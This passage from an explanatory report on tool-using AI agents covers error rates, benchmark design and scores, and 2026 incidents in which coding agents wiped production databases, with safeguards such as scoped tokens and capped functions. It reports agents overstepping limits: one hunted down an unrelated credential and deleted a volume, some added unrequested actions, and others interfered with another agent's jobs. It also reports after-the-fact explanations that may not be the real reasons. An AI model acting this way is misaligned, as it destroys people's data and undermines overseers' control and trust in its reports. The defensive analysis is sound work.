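Suppose the shop's assistant handles 100 refund requests in a day and makes about 300 calls. Six of the calls are malformed, but the framework rejects them and the planner corrects each one on its second try. For two requests, the planner never issues the refund. For a third, it refunds the wrong customer named Ana, and for a fourth, it refunds the right customer but emails her twice. The staff work in 20 sessions of five requests each, and the four mishandled requests fall in four different sessions.

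| What is counted | In the shop | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 6 of about 300 calls | 2% |
| Failed tasks | 3 of 100 tasks | 3% |
| Tasks with an unwanted change | 2 of 100 tasks | 2% |
| Tasks that harmed somebody | 1 of 100 tasks | 1% |
| Sessions with a failed task or an unwanted change | 4 of 20 sessions | 20% |

The error rate for the same day is 1% or 20%, depending on what counts as an error. A call is malformed if it doesn't match the function's schema. A task fails if the requested outcome is missing at the end. An unwanted change is a side effect the request didn't call for, and it is harmful if it leaves somebody worse off. The refund to the wrong Ana counts in every row except the first. The second email is an unwanted change that harms nobody. A strict grader would fail that task too, which would raise the failure rate to 4%.

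A test can count only the errors that show up in what its grader examines. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office work, distinguishes graders that check the agent's answer, a file it produced, the state of the databases afterwards, or a whole workflow, including its intermediate requirements. In CRMArena, for example, agents query a company's customer records and the grader checks only the answer, so an agent that answered correctly would get the same score even if it had damaged a record along the way.

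### The arithmetic of long plans

If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times.

| Steps | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

To finish a twenty-step task 95% of the time, a planner can afford only about one error in 390 steps.

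This formula assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, but in practice planners repair some of their errors. If the planner in the 99% column fixed half of its mistakes, only 0.5% of steps would leave an uncorrected error, and its success rate on twenty steps would rise from 82% to about 90%. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that capable agents often correct early mistakes, so a record of the first wrong step in a run may identify an error that didn't affect the outcome. The chance of repair varies a lot by type of error. A planner can nearly always retry a malformed call, but it seldom notices a wrong order number and can't take back an email.

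The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and they aren't. If `find_order` returns the wrong Ana's order, the refund and the email that follow are both wrong for the same reason. In 100 runs of twenty steps, a 1% error rate means about 20 wrong steps. These would spoil about 18 runs if they were scattered at random, but only about 7 if they came in groups of three within a run. But long tasks can also make each step harder, as they apparently did for GPT-5 in the test by Maekawa and colleagues. The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate failures, so a developer can't use the error rate per call to work out how often whole tasks will fail.

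Step scores can also be much higher than task scores. Ai2 (2026), a research institute that tests agents on scientific work, describes an agent that often completed 60% to 70% of the required steps but still failed to finish the task.

### Succeeding every time

Errors on repeated tries at the same task aren't independent either. The usual way to measure this comes from tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents released in 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds such agents. A second model plays a customer who wants, say, to change an order. The agent talks to this customer, follows a written policy and calls functions that read and change a database. The retail version has 15 functions, seven of which can change the database, and covers 500 users and 1,000 orders, according to *CAST* (2026). *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the agent passes if the final database is identical to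 the one correct outcome and its messages contain all the information the customer needed.

The measure is pass^k, the chance that *k* separate tries at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. The estimate for each task is the fraction of all possible sets of *k* recorded tries that contain only successes. With three successes in four tries, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. It rises with *k*, while pass^k falls.

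*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites early tau-bench results in which GPT-4o passed 61% of retail tasks on one try and 25% on all eight tries. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight tries only 2% of the time. Its chance of success therefore varied by task, with some tasks consistently easy for it and others consistently hard.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured this with newer models and many more tries. Their test, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 tasks from retail, travel booking, car insurance and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. As in tau-bench, a model plays the customer and gives some facts only when the agent asks for them. The grader checks the databases for missing, wrong and extra changes. Each model tried each task 20 times. The last column below, calculated from the other two, is a model's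 average success rate on the tasks it failed at least once.

| Model | One try | All 20 tries | Average on tasks it failed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 score nine points apart on a single try, but their failures are spread differently across tasks. Claude Opus 5 did nearly half the tasks correctly every time and usually failed the others. A developer could find many of the tasks it fails by testing and keep them away from the planner. Kimi-K3 failed at least once on more than four-fifths of the tasks, so one success is weak evidence that it will succeed on the same task again. Even 20 successes in a row don't prove that a planner is reliable, since one that fails 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of achieving that.

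Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, but the researchers reset the databases before every try. The shop can't do that, so retrying is riskier there. A failed first attempt may already have issued a refund, and the second attempt may issue another.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data analysis in several stages. GPT-6 Astra solved each task labelled "stop" either on all three tries or on none. Among tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the 13 agents solved no task on all three tries. Asking the same planner again would rarely have helped with those tasks.

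### The Berkeley leaderboard

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began as a test of single calls. The model receives a request and some functions, and the grader compares the structure of the model's call with the correct one, without running it. This method is quick and covers thousands of functions, but it can't show what a call would have changed. Later versions added longer conversations, including some in which a function or a required parameter is missing, and version 4 added web search and memory.

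*bfcl_v4*, a documentation page for the testing toolkit EvalScope, lists the current weights. Web search and memory count for 40% of the score and longer conversations for 30%. The remaining 30% is split equally among single-turn tests written for the benchmark, single-turn tests called "live", and tests of whether the model makes a call when no function fits.

LLM Reference's *BFCL* tracker listed 56 model variants in late October 2026, with scores from 7.2 to 77.5. If the highest-scoring variant had been perfect on the three simpler parts, it would have averaged 68% on the rest. Albayaydh and colleagues likewise report that leading models choose functions well in a single turn but do much worse when they must keep track of changes over several turns or decide whether to make a call.

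The rate of well-formed or well-chosen calls therefore mostly measures a step that models rarely get wrong, and it matters less to the shop than whether Ana got her money.

### Newer versions of tau-bench

Some parts of the tau-bench family no longer separate the best models because they are too easy. In the telecom part, the customer also has functions, such as one that switches a phone setting, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%.

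On the airline part, GPT-5.1 ranked first in OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results on 20 November 2026, with 80.0%. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many companies that run models, and it repeats this test continuously to compare those companies, so its scores depend on the provider as well as the model. GPT-5.1 was a year old by then, so its lead suggests that something other than planning ability limits the scores, possibly the tasks themselves. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that tau-bench still contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one right answer, even after several rounds of corrections.

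In March 2026 Sierra added a much harder part, set in a bank. Its paper *𝜏-knowledge* describes 698 internal documents that the agent has to search for the relevant rules and procedures. Some of the functions appear only in those documents. The average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 calls. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks on one try and 9.3% on all four tries. When given the right documents, it still passed only about 40%, so finding them was just part of the difficulty.

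Scores have since doubled. GPT-5.5 solved 37.4% of the tasks on one try and 20.6% on all four tries. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent tester's live scoreboard, now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The best planner still fails about half of these tasks.

Sierra also noticed that many models did everything the task required and then added something helpful that nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. The grader compares the whole database, so a model that takes an extra action like this fails the task.

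### Tests on real function servers

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, tests agents on 1,000 tasks, most of which need three to six calls across more than one server. It uses 36 working MCP servers, including ones for web search, maps, GitHub and Slack, so agents get real error messages and delays. The request never names a function, and the agent sees 10 to 25 functions, including several that look plausible but aren't needed.

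The latest scores from Scale AI are 88.1% for Muse Spark 1.1, 87.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 85.8% for Claude Opus 5. Each has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the first two could easily be due to chance.

These percentages are a little generous. The grader splits the correct answer into claims, gives full, half or no credit for each, and passes the task at 75%, so an answer with one of four facts wrong still passes. The grader checks only the final answer, so MCP-Atlas measures how often planners fail to find information but not how often they make unwanted changes.

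*MCPMark* has 127 tasks that require agents to create, change and delete records, and a script checks the result. In the original results, which are now largely outdated, GPT-5 did best, completing 52.6% of tasks on one try and 33.9% on all four tries.

Thinkingbox-Bench connects its functions through the same protocol, but to simulated businesses, so its researchers can check every record afterwards. No model does very well on it. GPT-5.4 scored 65.4% on one try, about the same as Claude Opus 5, while the newer GPT-6 Astra scored only 58.3%. Scores vary widely by type of business. Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of the retail tasks and 50% of the booking tasks. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 69% in retail and 8% in car insurance, so a planner's results at a shop are a poor guide to how it would do at an insurer.

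Li, Ko and colleagues sorted the failed runs by their most prominent fault. On average, 80% were failures to recover. In these runs, a function returned an error, a lookup found nothing or a precondition wasn't met, and the agent either got stuck or carried on as though the call had worked. The figure was 96% for Claude Opus 5. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a planner's ability to repair its mistakes matters about as much as how often it makes them.

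### Unwanted changes in WorkBench

*WorkBench* (2024) tests for both wrong actions and unfinished tasks. An agent works in a simulated office with five databases: a calendar, an inbox, a customer list, website statistics and a project board. When the agent finishes, the grader compares all five with their expected state, without using a second model as a judge. The agent can reach that state by any sequence of actions.

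*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) repeated the test in June 2026 with 24 models, 26 functions and 690 tasks. It counts a side effect as harmful when the agent took a wrong action, such as emailing the wrong person. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with a wrong action | Share of failures with a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024 test) | 43% | 26% | 46% |
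| GPT-5.1 | 60.0% | 18.1% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 13.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.0% | 3.0% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 2.5% | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | 83% |

Wrong actions have become much rarer, and Styles and Miller are right that the models that finish the most tasks also do the least damage. These models do less damage because they fail less often, but when they do fail, they still usually change something they shouldn't. Claude Fable 5 failed 16 of the 690 tasks and took a wrong action in 13 of them. These figures come from Styles and Miller's own table, and they contradict the paper's conclusion that the strongest agents "now fail almost entirely in harmless ways".

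"Harmful" here includes mistakes that are easy to undo. For example, one user wanted a meeting with a colleague only if the colleague had overdue tasks. The colleague had two tasks due that day and none overdue, but the model booked the meeting anyway. Somebody could cancel it in seconds. In the terms used for the shop, the 1.9% is a rate of unwanted changes, and the rate of real harm would be lower. The 690 tasks come from 69 templates with ten versions each, so the 13 wrong actions may reflect only two or three misunderstandings.

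Several errors that older models made no longer occur. GPT-4 often failed to write its calls in the required format, but models now produce structured calls directly. The remaining errors are mostly reasoning mistakes. For example, most search functions in WorkBench return at most five results, and their descriptions state this limit, but models sometimes receive five calendar events and assume there are no more.

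Thinkingbox-Bench allows a rough comparison of how often a model's call succeeds but makes the wrong change. This was the main fault in 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's failures, or about 0.7% of all its runs, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.4 and 22% for the much older o3-pro. These are minimums, because the researchers gave each failed run only one label, and a run labeled as a failure to recover may also have changed a record wrongly.

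### Faulty tests and graders

When a planner rarely fails, grading mistakes can make up much of its measured failure rate. If a planner fails 2% of its tasks and the grader wrongly fails 2% of the correct ones, the measured failure rate will be about 4%, and about half of the recorded failures will be grading errors.

Mistakes of this size are common. Styles and Miller found many in the original WorkBench. Its grader had failed agents that copied an email's text exactly, because line breaks were formatted differently in the request and the answer key. It had also failed any agent that refused to move a meeting past 6 p.m., although the instructions forbade meetings that late. After the corrections, GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57%. In April 2026, Scale AI gave MCP-Atlas a better grader, retries after temporary server errors and a higher limit on calls. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from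 62.3% in the original paper to 69.8% under the new rules. A reader who didn't know the benchmarks had changed could mistake either increase for progress in the models.

Using models as graders adds another source of error. In a check of 100 MCP-Atlas tasks, the model that graded the claims agreed with the majority of three people 78% of the time. Models are worse at explaining failures. When Bi and colleagues asked models to diagnose failed runs, the best one, GPT-5.1, was right 18% of the time. When a model has sorted failures by cause, the breakdown is therefore less reliable than the pass rate reported with it.

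Models may also have seen the answers in training. WorkBench has been public since 2024 and has no secret tasks, so Styles and Miller treat models' improvement on it over time as an upper bound on their real improvement. Scale AI keeps half of the MCP-Atlas tasks private, so scores on the two halves can be compared. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% on the public half, and its overall score of 70.6% implies about 66% on the private half. The gap is probably due to easier public tasks rather than memorisation, because o3-pro, which came out before MCP-Atlas did, has a gap almost as large.

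Even a perfect grader can only assess the tasks in its benchmark. The simulated customers in Thinkingbox-Bench are cooperative and never change their minds. The WorkBench inbox holds 500 emails and no spam, and Styles and Miller expect planners to do worse in a real office. Test conditions can affect results as much as the model does. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* reports that text agents with reasoning passed about 85% of its customer-service tasks, while voice agents passed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with accents, background noise and interruptions. Voice agents often misheard one letter of a name or email address, couldn't identify the customer, and then failed the rest of the task.

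### Rates in everyday use

A company can't calculate its planner's error rate from its logs, because the logs don't record what the planner should have done. They record rejected calls and timeouts, but a refund to the wrong customer appears as a success. Published figures from deployed planners therefore tend to cover the errors that software can detect. One example is the share of requests at Alibaba Cloud that produced no call.

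Collections of incidents, such as the 290 reports of misused files and OWASP's records, can't show how often planners make errors either, and they miss most harmless mistakes. If Ana gets the same email twice, she will probably delete one and not report it, so the most common unwanted changes are the least likely to be recorded.

Test scores could overstate the damage in use, because people watch many agents while they work and learn which tasks not to hand over. The scores could also understate it, because real requests are vaguer than test tasks and some of what agents read comes from attackers.

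Most of these tests would miss a planner that goes beyond its authorised tasks. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because it had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A planner with that fault could score well on MCP-Atlas, which grades only the answer. WorkBench and Thinkingbox-Bench would detect the fault if the planner changed a record, but not if it only read records it wasn't authorised to read.

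The shop can estimate its own error rate by running typical requests on a copy of its systems and checking the records afterwards. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of tasks go wrong, it needs about 300 runs in a row without an error, and the requests have to resemble what staff ask for. A 1% rate may still be too high, since it would mean five mistakes a day if the shop handles 500 requests daily. The harm depends on whether those mistakes are duplicate emails or refunds to strangers.

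## Incidents examined step by step

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The customer recovered the data by hand, and Replit added safeguards afterwards.

Developers have reported many similar losses since. The useful questions about each are what the user asked for, which call caused the loss, which credential allowed it, whether anyone had to approve it, and how much data was recovered. Three cases from 2026 show how much the answers vary.

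### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It rented its servers from Railway, a cloud host. On Friday 24 April the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post written the next day, gives this sequence:

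1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a disk that holds a service's data.
3. It went looking for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the job.
4. It ran a shell command that sent a `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, the interface that programs use instead of the website.
5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database and its backups.

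The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had asked for it or had to confirm it. A volume deleted on Railway's website stays recoverable for 48 hours, but the API deleted this one immediately.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands. Crane presents this as a confession to breaking explicit safety rules, but the quoted rule covers Git commands, not Railway's API. The explanation is also weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes it afterwards from the conversation and can produce a plausible reason whether or not it is the real one. The request is much better evidence, since Crane and Railway both published it.

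Accounts differ on which key the agent used and how it got it. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found an Amazon Web Services key. That is almost certainly wrong, because the published request went to Railway and carried a Railway token. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said a rogue AI was "granted" a fully permissioned token, but Crane and Railway's post both say the agent found the token on the user's machine.

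Crane and Railway also disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane had created this one to add and remove web domains, and says that Railway never warned him it could do anything else. He calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning unlimited. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that Railway had tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment within a project. Crane's token covered his whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the website made this kind the easiest to create. Both sides have a point, because Railway did have narrower tokens, but Crane needed one that allowed only changes to domains.

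Crane first restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday his customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were, so he helped them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered everything. In the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), both Crane and Cooper say that the recovery took 30 minutes, counting from when the two got in touch, more than 30 hours after the database was deleted. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway keeps separate disaster backups in another location, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

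Another Railway customer got a different answer that month. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, the customer asks for any snapshot of a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. The difference may have a technical reason, but Crane's post had also drawn 6.8 million views within days. Nobody in Crane's position could have counted on getting the data back.

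Railway has since changed the API so that volumes deleted through it stay recoverable for 48 hours too, according to its *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026).

### A comparison website, July 2026

In late July a developer was reworking a personal website that compares software tools. The developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database, hosted on Supabase, and let it read the code, run commands and repair the database's contents and structure. Ten minutes later all 22 tables were empty. The developer described the incident on Reddit, and *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells it in detail.

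The harmful command was `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma is a program for managing the structure of databases, and this command compares two versions of a structure. To do that, it can replay a project's saved changes in a scratch database, called a shadow database, which it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database as the shadow database. Prisma emptied the production database and rebuilt the tables from an out-of-date set of saved changes. That set didn't include the tables for blog posts and API keys, so those tables weren't rebuilt.

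Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so developers have to supply the address of one. Prisma explains that the program then wipes whatever is at that address without a confirmation prompt. Its documentation warned against giving the real database's address. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on the company's blog, Madden (2026) says that Prisma 8 removes the shadow database. This is a better fix than the warning because it doesn't depend on an agent reading the documentation.

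Unlike Cursor at PocketOS, this agent didn't have to search for a credential, because the developer had given it access to production with no restricted role and no approval step. It also detected the damage by itself. It stopped its routine updates, wrote that it might have caused harm, and then reported that it had wiped the database. In most of the 290 reports of misused files, agents continued without detecting the problem. Here the developer learned of the loss sooner, but the agent's report couldn't restore the tables.

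Nearly 130 entries on tools, 21 comparisons, and user accounts, reviews and likes were lost, and backups covered only part of this data. The developer rebuilt some of the rest from other sources. According to the public AI Incident Database, most of the content was "recovered or rebuilt". Recovering and rebuilding are different outcomes, because a developer can easily rewrite a description of a software tool but not a visitor's review.

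The whole account comes from one pseudonymous developer. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), a summary by a security company, mentions that the developer also posted logs. The story is probably true, because the damage matches what Prisma says its program does when someone gives it the wrong address.

### DataTalks.Club, March 2026

Alexey Grigorev, founder of DataTalks.Club, lost the club's entire production database in March. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* summarises the account he published. Grigorev was building a new website with Claude Code on infrastructure that the club's course platform also used. The agent created some duplicates by mistake and deleted the database while trying to remove them. AWS, which hosted the database, restored the data within 24 hours.

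Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written configuration. It is both convenient and dangerous because one command can change a whole system. The agent's credential, whatever it was, allowed it to delete the course platform's database, even though the new website didn't need access to that database.

This mistake is easier to understand than the one at PocketOS. The duplicates did need deleting, but the agent got the scope of the deletion wrong.

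### Which restriction would have helped

| Restriction | PocketOS | Comparison website | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credential for one project only | Probably not | No | Yes, with the new website as its own project |
| A credential that can't delete volumes, databases or tables | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A 48-hour delay before the host deletes anything | Much shorter outage | No | Probably a shorter outage |
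| An instruction to avoid destructive commands | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

The best single restriction for PocketOS would have been a token that could only change domains. A project token might not have prevented the deletion. If the domains belonged to the production system, Crane would have needed a token for production, and that token could presumably still have deleted the volume. The staging environment made no difference because the actual token worked outside it.

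The comparison website's agent, by contrast, was working on the right database, so limiting it to that database would have changed nothing. A role that could edit rows but not remove tables would have blocked the wipe, but also the structural repairs the developer wanted. The developer would have done better to give the agent a copy of the database and no access to the original. A delay by Supabase on deleting whole databases wouldn't have helped, because Prisma emptied the database without deleting it.

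At DataTalks.Club, separate infrastructure for the new website would have prevented the damage. Banning the agent from deleting anything would also have worked, but Grigorev would then have had to remove the duplicates himself.

Instructions look like a weak safeguard in all three cases, for different reasons. The PocketOS agent had at least one rule about destructive commands but didn't apply it until afterwards. The comparison website's agent apparently didn't know that its command was destructive. A person asked to approve that command might have missed the danger too, because `diff` usually means a harmless comparison and the only warning sign was an address in the wrong place.

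Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for the best model Anthropic sold. The July agent ran a newer model and still emptied a production database, so a better model doesn't replace any of the restrictions in the table.

### What carries over to a short list of functions

All three agents could run their own commands. The shop's planner has no shell, so it can't search a disk for tokens or write its own request to a hosting company. Even if the shop added an `add_domain` function with a token as broad as Crane's, the function's code could limit what the planner did with the token, as it can with the shop's payment key.

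Railway offers agents a similar arrangement, an MCP server with a fixed set of functions. Abdelwahab says this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but that claim is too strong. An agent that also has a shell can bypass the server if it finds a token, much as Crane's agent bypassed the safeguards on Railway's website. And if one of the fixed functions can delete a volume, the agent can still choose the wrong volume.

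The July mistake applies most directly here, because it was an ordinary wrong argument. The shop might add a function for practising imports, `load_test_orders`, which empties a database and fills it with invented orders. If the database's address is a parameter, the planner can supply the real database's address, and the call will pass every format check. The developer can prevent this by writing the test database's address into the function, so that the planner doesn't supply it.

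A clean-up like the one at DataTalks.Club would do less damage in the shop, because `delete_customer` takes one customer at a time. The planner might still delete the record that holds Ana's orders when asked to remove a duplicate record for her.

The PocketOS case also shows that whether people can undo an action can depend on how it was performed. Railway's customers could reverse a deletion made on the website but not the same deletion made through the API, and functions normally use APIs. The shop's staff may know that they can cancel a refund within an hour of issuing it on the payment company's website, and assume that they can cancel the planner's refunds too. The developer should check by issuing a small refund with `issue_refund` and then trying to cancel it.

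### What collections of incidents can establish

Two public collections include the PocketOS incident: the AI Incident Database and the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The AI Incident Database also has an entry for the comparison website.

The entries are only as reliable as their sources. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) labels its summary as AI-generated and lists "significant data loss" among the results, although PocketOS recovered its data. The AI Incident Database's PocketOS entry links to one article, PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), about Crane's complaints. The database's July entry traces back to a single Reddit user. A case can therefore appear in several collections and dozens of articles and still rest on one person's account.

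Accounts of an incident are sometimes wrong. On 14 October, Örn (2026) relayed a story from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet about the reality series *The Challenge* in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*. Unnamed sources had told the paper that the production company gave an AI agent access to a server, and that the agent erased the finished edit of a whole season. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated the claim, while Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026) treated it as disputed.

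Five days later Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the season needed a new edit and moved to 2027. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* reports the same denial. TV4 has a reputation to protect, but its explanation was on the record and unflattering. Örn's account names no agent, command or credential, so readers could not tell whether an agent or a person was responsible for the deletion.

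Even a sincere first-hand report may not settle the cause of an incident. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the company's Antigravity agent describes trying to fix an administrator's access to an app and finding the entire database empty. When the user asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had deleted everything while resetting a password. That may well be right, but the explanation came from after-the-fact questioning, like the PocketOS confession.

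However common or rare a problem is, one well-documented case is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, as the staging environment did at PocketOS. A case can also reveal a danger that few developers would think to test for, such as a comparison command that empties a database.

Like the 290 reports, these collections can't show how often agents do damage or which agent is safest. A rise in entries could mean that agents are doing more damage, that more people are using them, or that journalists have become more interested. The collections probably also favour victims who can speak freely. The three losses here hit a small company, a course community and a hobby project, whose owners could each publish the story themselves. Lawyers would advise a large company that lost customer records to say as little as possible. All three owners got most of their data back, but that doesn't mean recovery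 is usual.

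## Limits the developer sets in advance

A token that could only change web domains would have protected PocketOS's database, whatever the agent guessed about the staging environment. The developer sets such limits once, based on the assistant's job, and ordinary software applies them unchanged to every call.

### Five levels of restriction

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels at which a developer can narrow an agent's access: which functions the planner sees, whether the current step needs the function it picked, which arguments the function accepts, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. A sub-agent is a second agent that does part of the first agent's task.

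Suppose the shop decides that its assistant is for refunds only. Staff will change addresses and delete records on the shop's own admin page. The planner may ask a sub-agent to word an apology. The policy could then look like this:

| Level | Rule for the shop's assistant |
|---|---|
| Visible functions | `find_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email` |
| When each may run | A refund only for an order that `find_order` has returned in this session; an email only after the payment service confirms the refund |
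| Arguments | `issue_refund` takes an order number and pays that order's price, up to 50 euros, once per order and ten times a day; `send_email` takes an order number and a message |
| Data returned | Customer's name, item, price, purchase date and refund status, without addresses or comments |
| Sub-agent | A first name, the item and the amount, with no functions |

The rules support each other. Because `send_email` looks up the customer's address itself, `find_order` no longer has to return it. Leaving out the comment field keeps a stranger's instruction from reaching the planner, which no longer has `update_address` to call anyway. But it can also keep out useful information, such as a note that a replacement lamp is already in the post. A separate field that only staff can write in would preserve such notes.

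Many of these rules follow from the eight measures that OWASP recommends against excessive agency:

1. Give the agent only the extensions (packages of functions) it needs.
2. Keep the functions in each extension to a minimum.
3. Avoid open-ended functions, such as one that runs shell commands.
4. Give each extension the fewest possible permissions on other systems.
5. Carry out each action with the identity and permissions of the user who asked for it.
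6. Require a person's approval for high-impact actions.
7. Have the receiving systems check every request.
8. Clean up what goes into the model and what comes out.

OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately, because they don't prevent a bad call and only limit the damage.

### Narrow functions in place of general ones

The shop's developer could have started with `run_query`, which runs any database query. It takes five minutes to write and can find Ana's order, but it can also empty the customer table. `find_order` contains one fixed query with blanks for the customer and the item, so a bad argument can at worst make it return the wrong order.

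Adding a narrow function isn't enough if the general one stays available. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of excess privilege, describes two situations in which models choose the broader function. When a request has several targets, they pick a function that works across many resources, although they could call the single-target one several times. When the narrow function lacks an optional feature, they use a broader function that has it. A planner asked to refund six customers may therefore call `run_query` if the developer hasn't removed it.

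Other companies' servers tend to supply many functions at once. In late 2025, GitHub's official MCP server offered over 90, including `delete_file`, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). Most programs that connect agents to such servers gave users no easy way to pick a safe subset, and nearly all automatically enabled new functions when a server added them. A developer should therefore list the functions the planner may use, because a list of forbidden functions won't cover those the server adds later.

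What the prompt says about a planner's options can strongly affect its behavior, even when its permissions stay the same. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), two agents each prepared a software release on a shared system. Either agent could technically cancel the other's jobs, but its written assignment covered only its own. The function for acting against the other agent was always available, but the prompt listed such actions as options only in some conditions. Each of three models ran 52 times in each condition. Without the listing, no agent interfered. With the listing, a competitive reward and a statement of what interfering would gain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18.

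Hiding a function the planner doesn't need probably prevents many accidental calls, but it doesn't revoke the planner's access. If the function's name appears in an injected comment, the planner can still call it unless the framework blocks the call.

### Caps and recipients in code

The shop's limits on refunds fit in a few lines. In outline:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id):
    order = orders.get(order_id)
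    if order.refunded or order.price > 50:
        return "Refused: a person must handle this refund."
    if refunds_in_last_24_hours() >= 10:
        return "Refused: daily limit reached."
    return payments.refund(order_id, order.price)
```

The refusals are in plain words so that the planner can pass them on to staff and is less likely to guess at what went wrong.

A developer can also put such limits in a gateway, a separate program that every call passes through. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one that uses rules written in Cedar, a language for access policies. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that the gateway refuses every call unless some policy permits it, and that one matching ban overrides any number of permits. Its example lets only a user called John use a refund function, for "$500 or less", but the condition in the code is `context.input.amount < 500`, so the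 gateway would refuse a refund of exactly 500 dollars. The mistake is harmless there, but a similar one at the shop could block every 50-euro lamp. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes a mode that logs each decision without enforcing it, which would let a developer find such mistakes before customers do.

The gateway checks each call separately and can't compare dates. It can cap each refund at 50 euros, but the developer has to enforce a limit of ten refunds a day or a 30-day refund period in the function or the payment service.

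Arguments can also carry too much information. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found unnecessary personal data in 81% to 88% of models' calls. For example, a weather function needs only a city, but its location field will accept a street address. Software that trimmed the arguments according to each function's schema removed 89% of the unnecessary data on average. Functions that need precise data, such as mapping functions, failed unless a developer had marked which fields to leave untrimmed.

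### The worst daily loss

With both limits in place, the most the shop can lose through `issue_refund` in a day is:

50 euros per refund × 10 refunds = 500 euros

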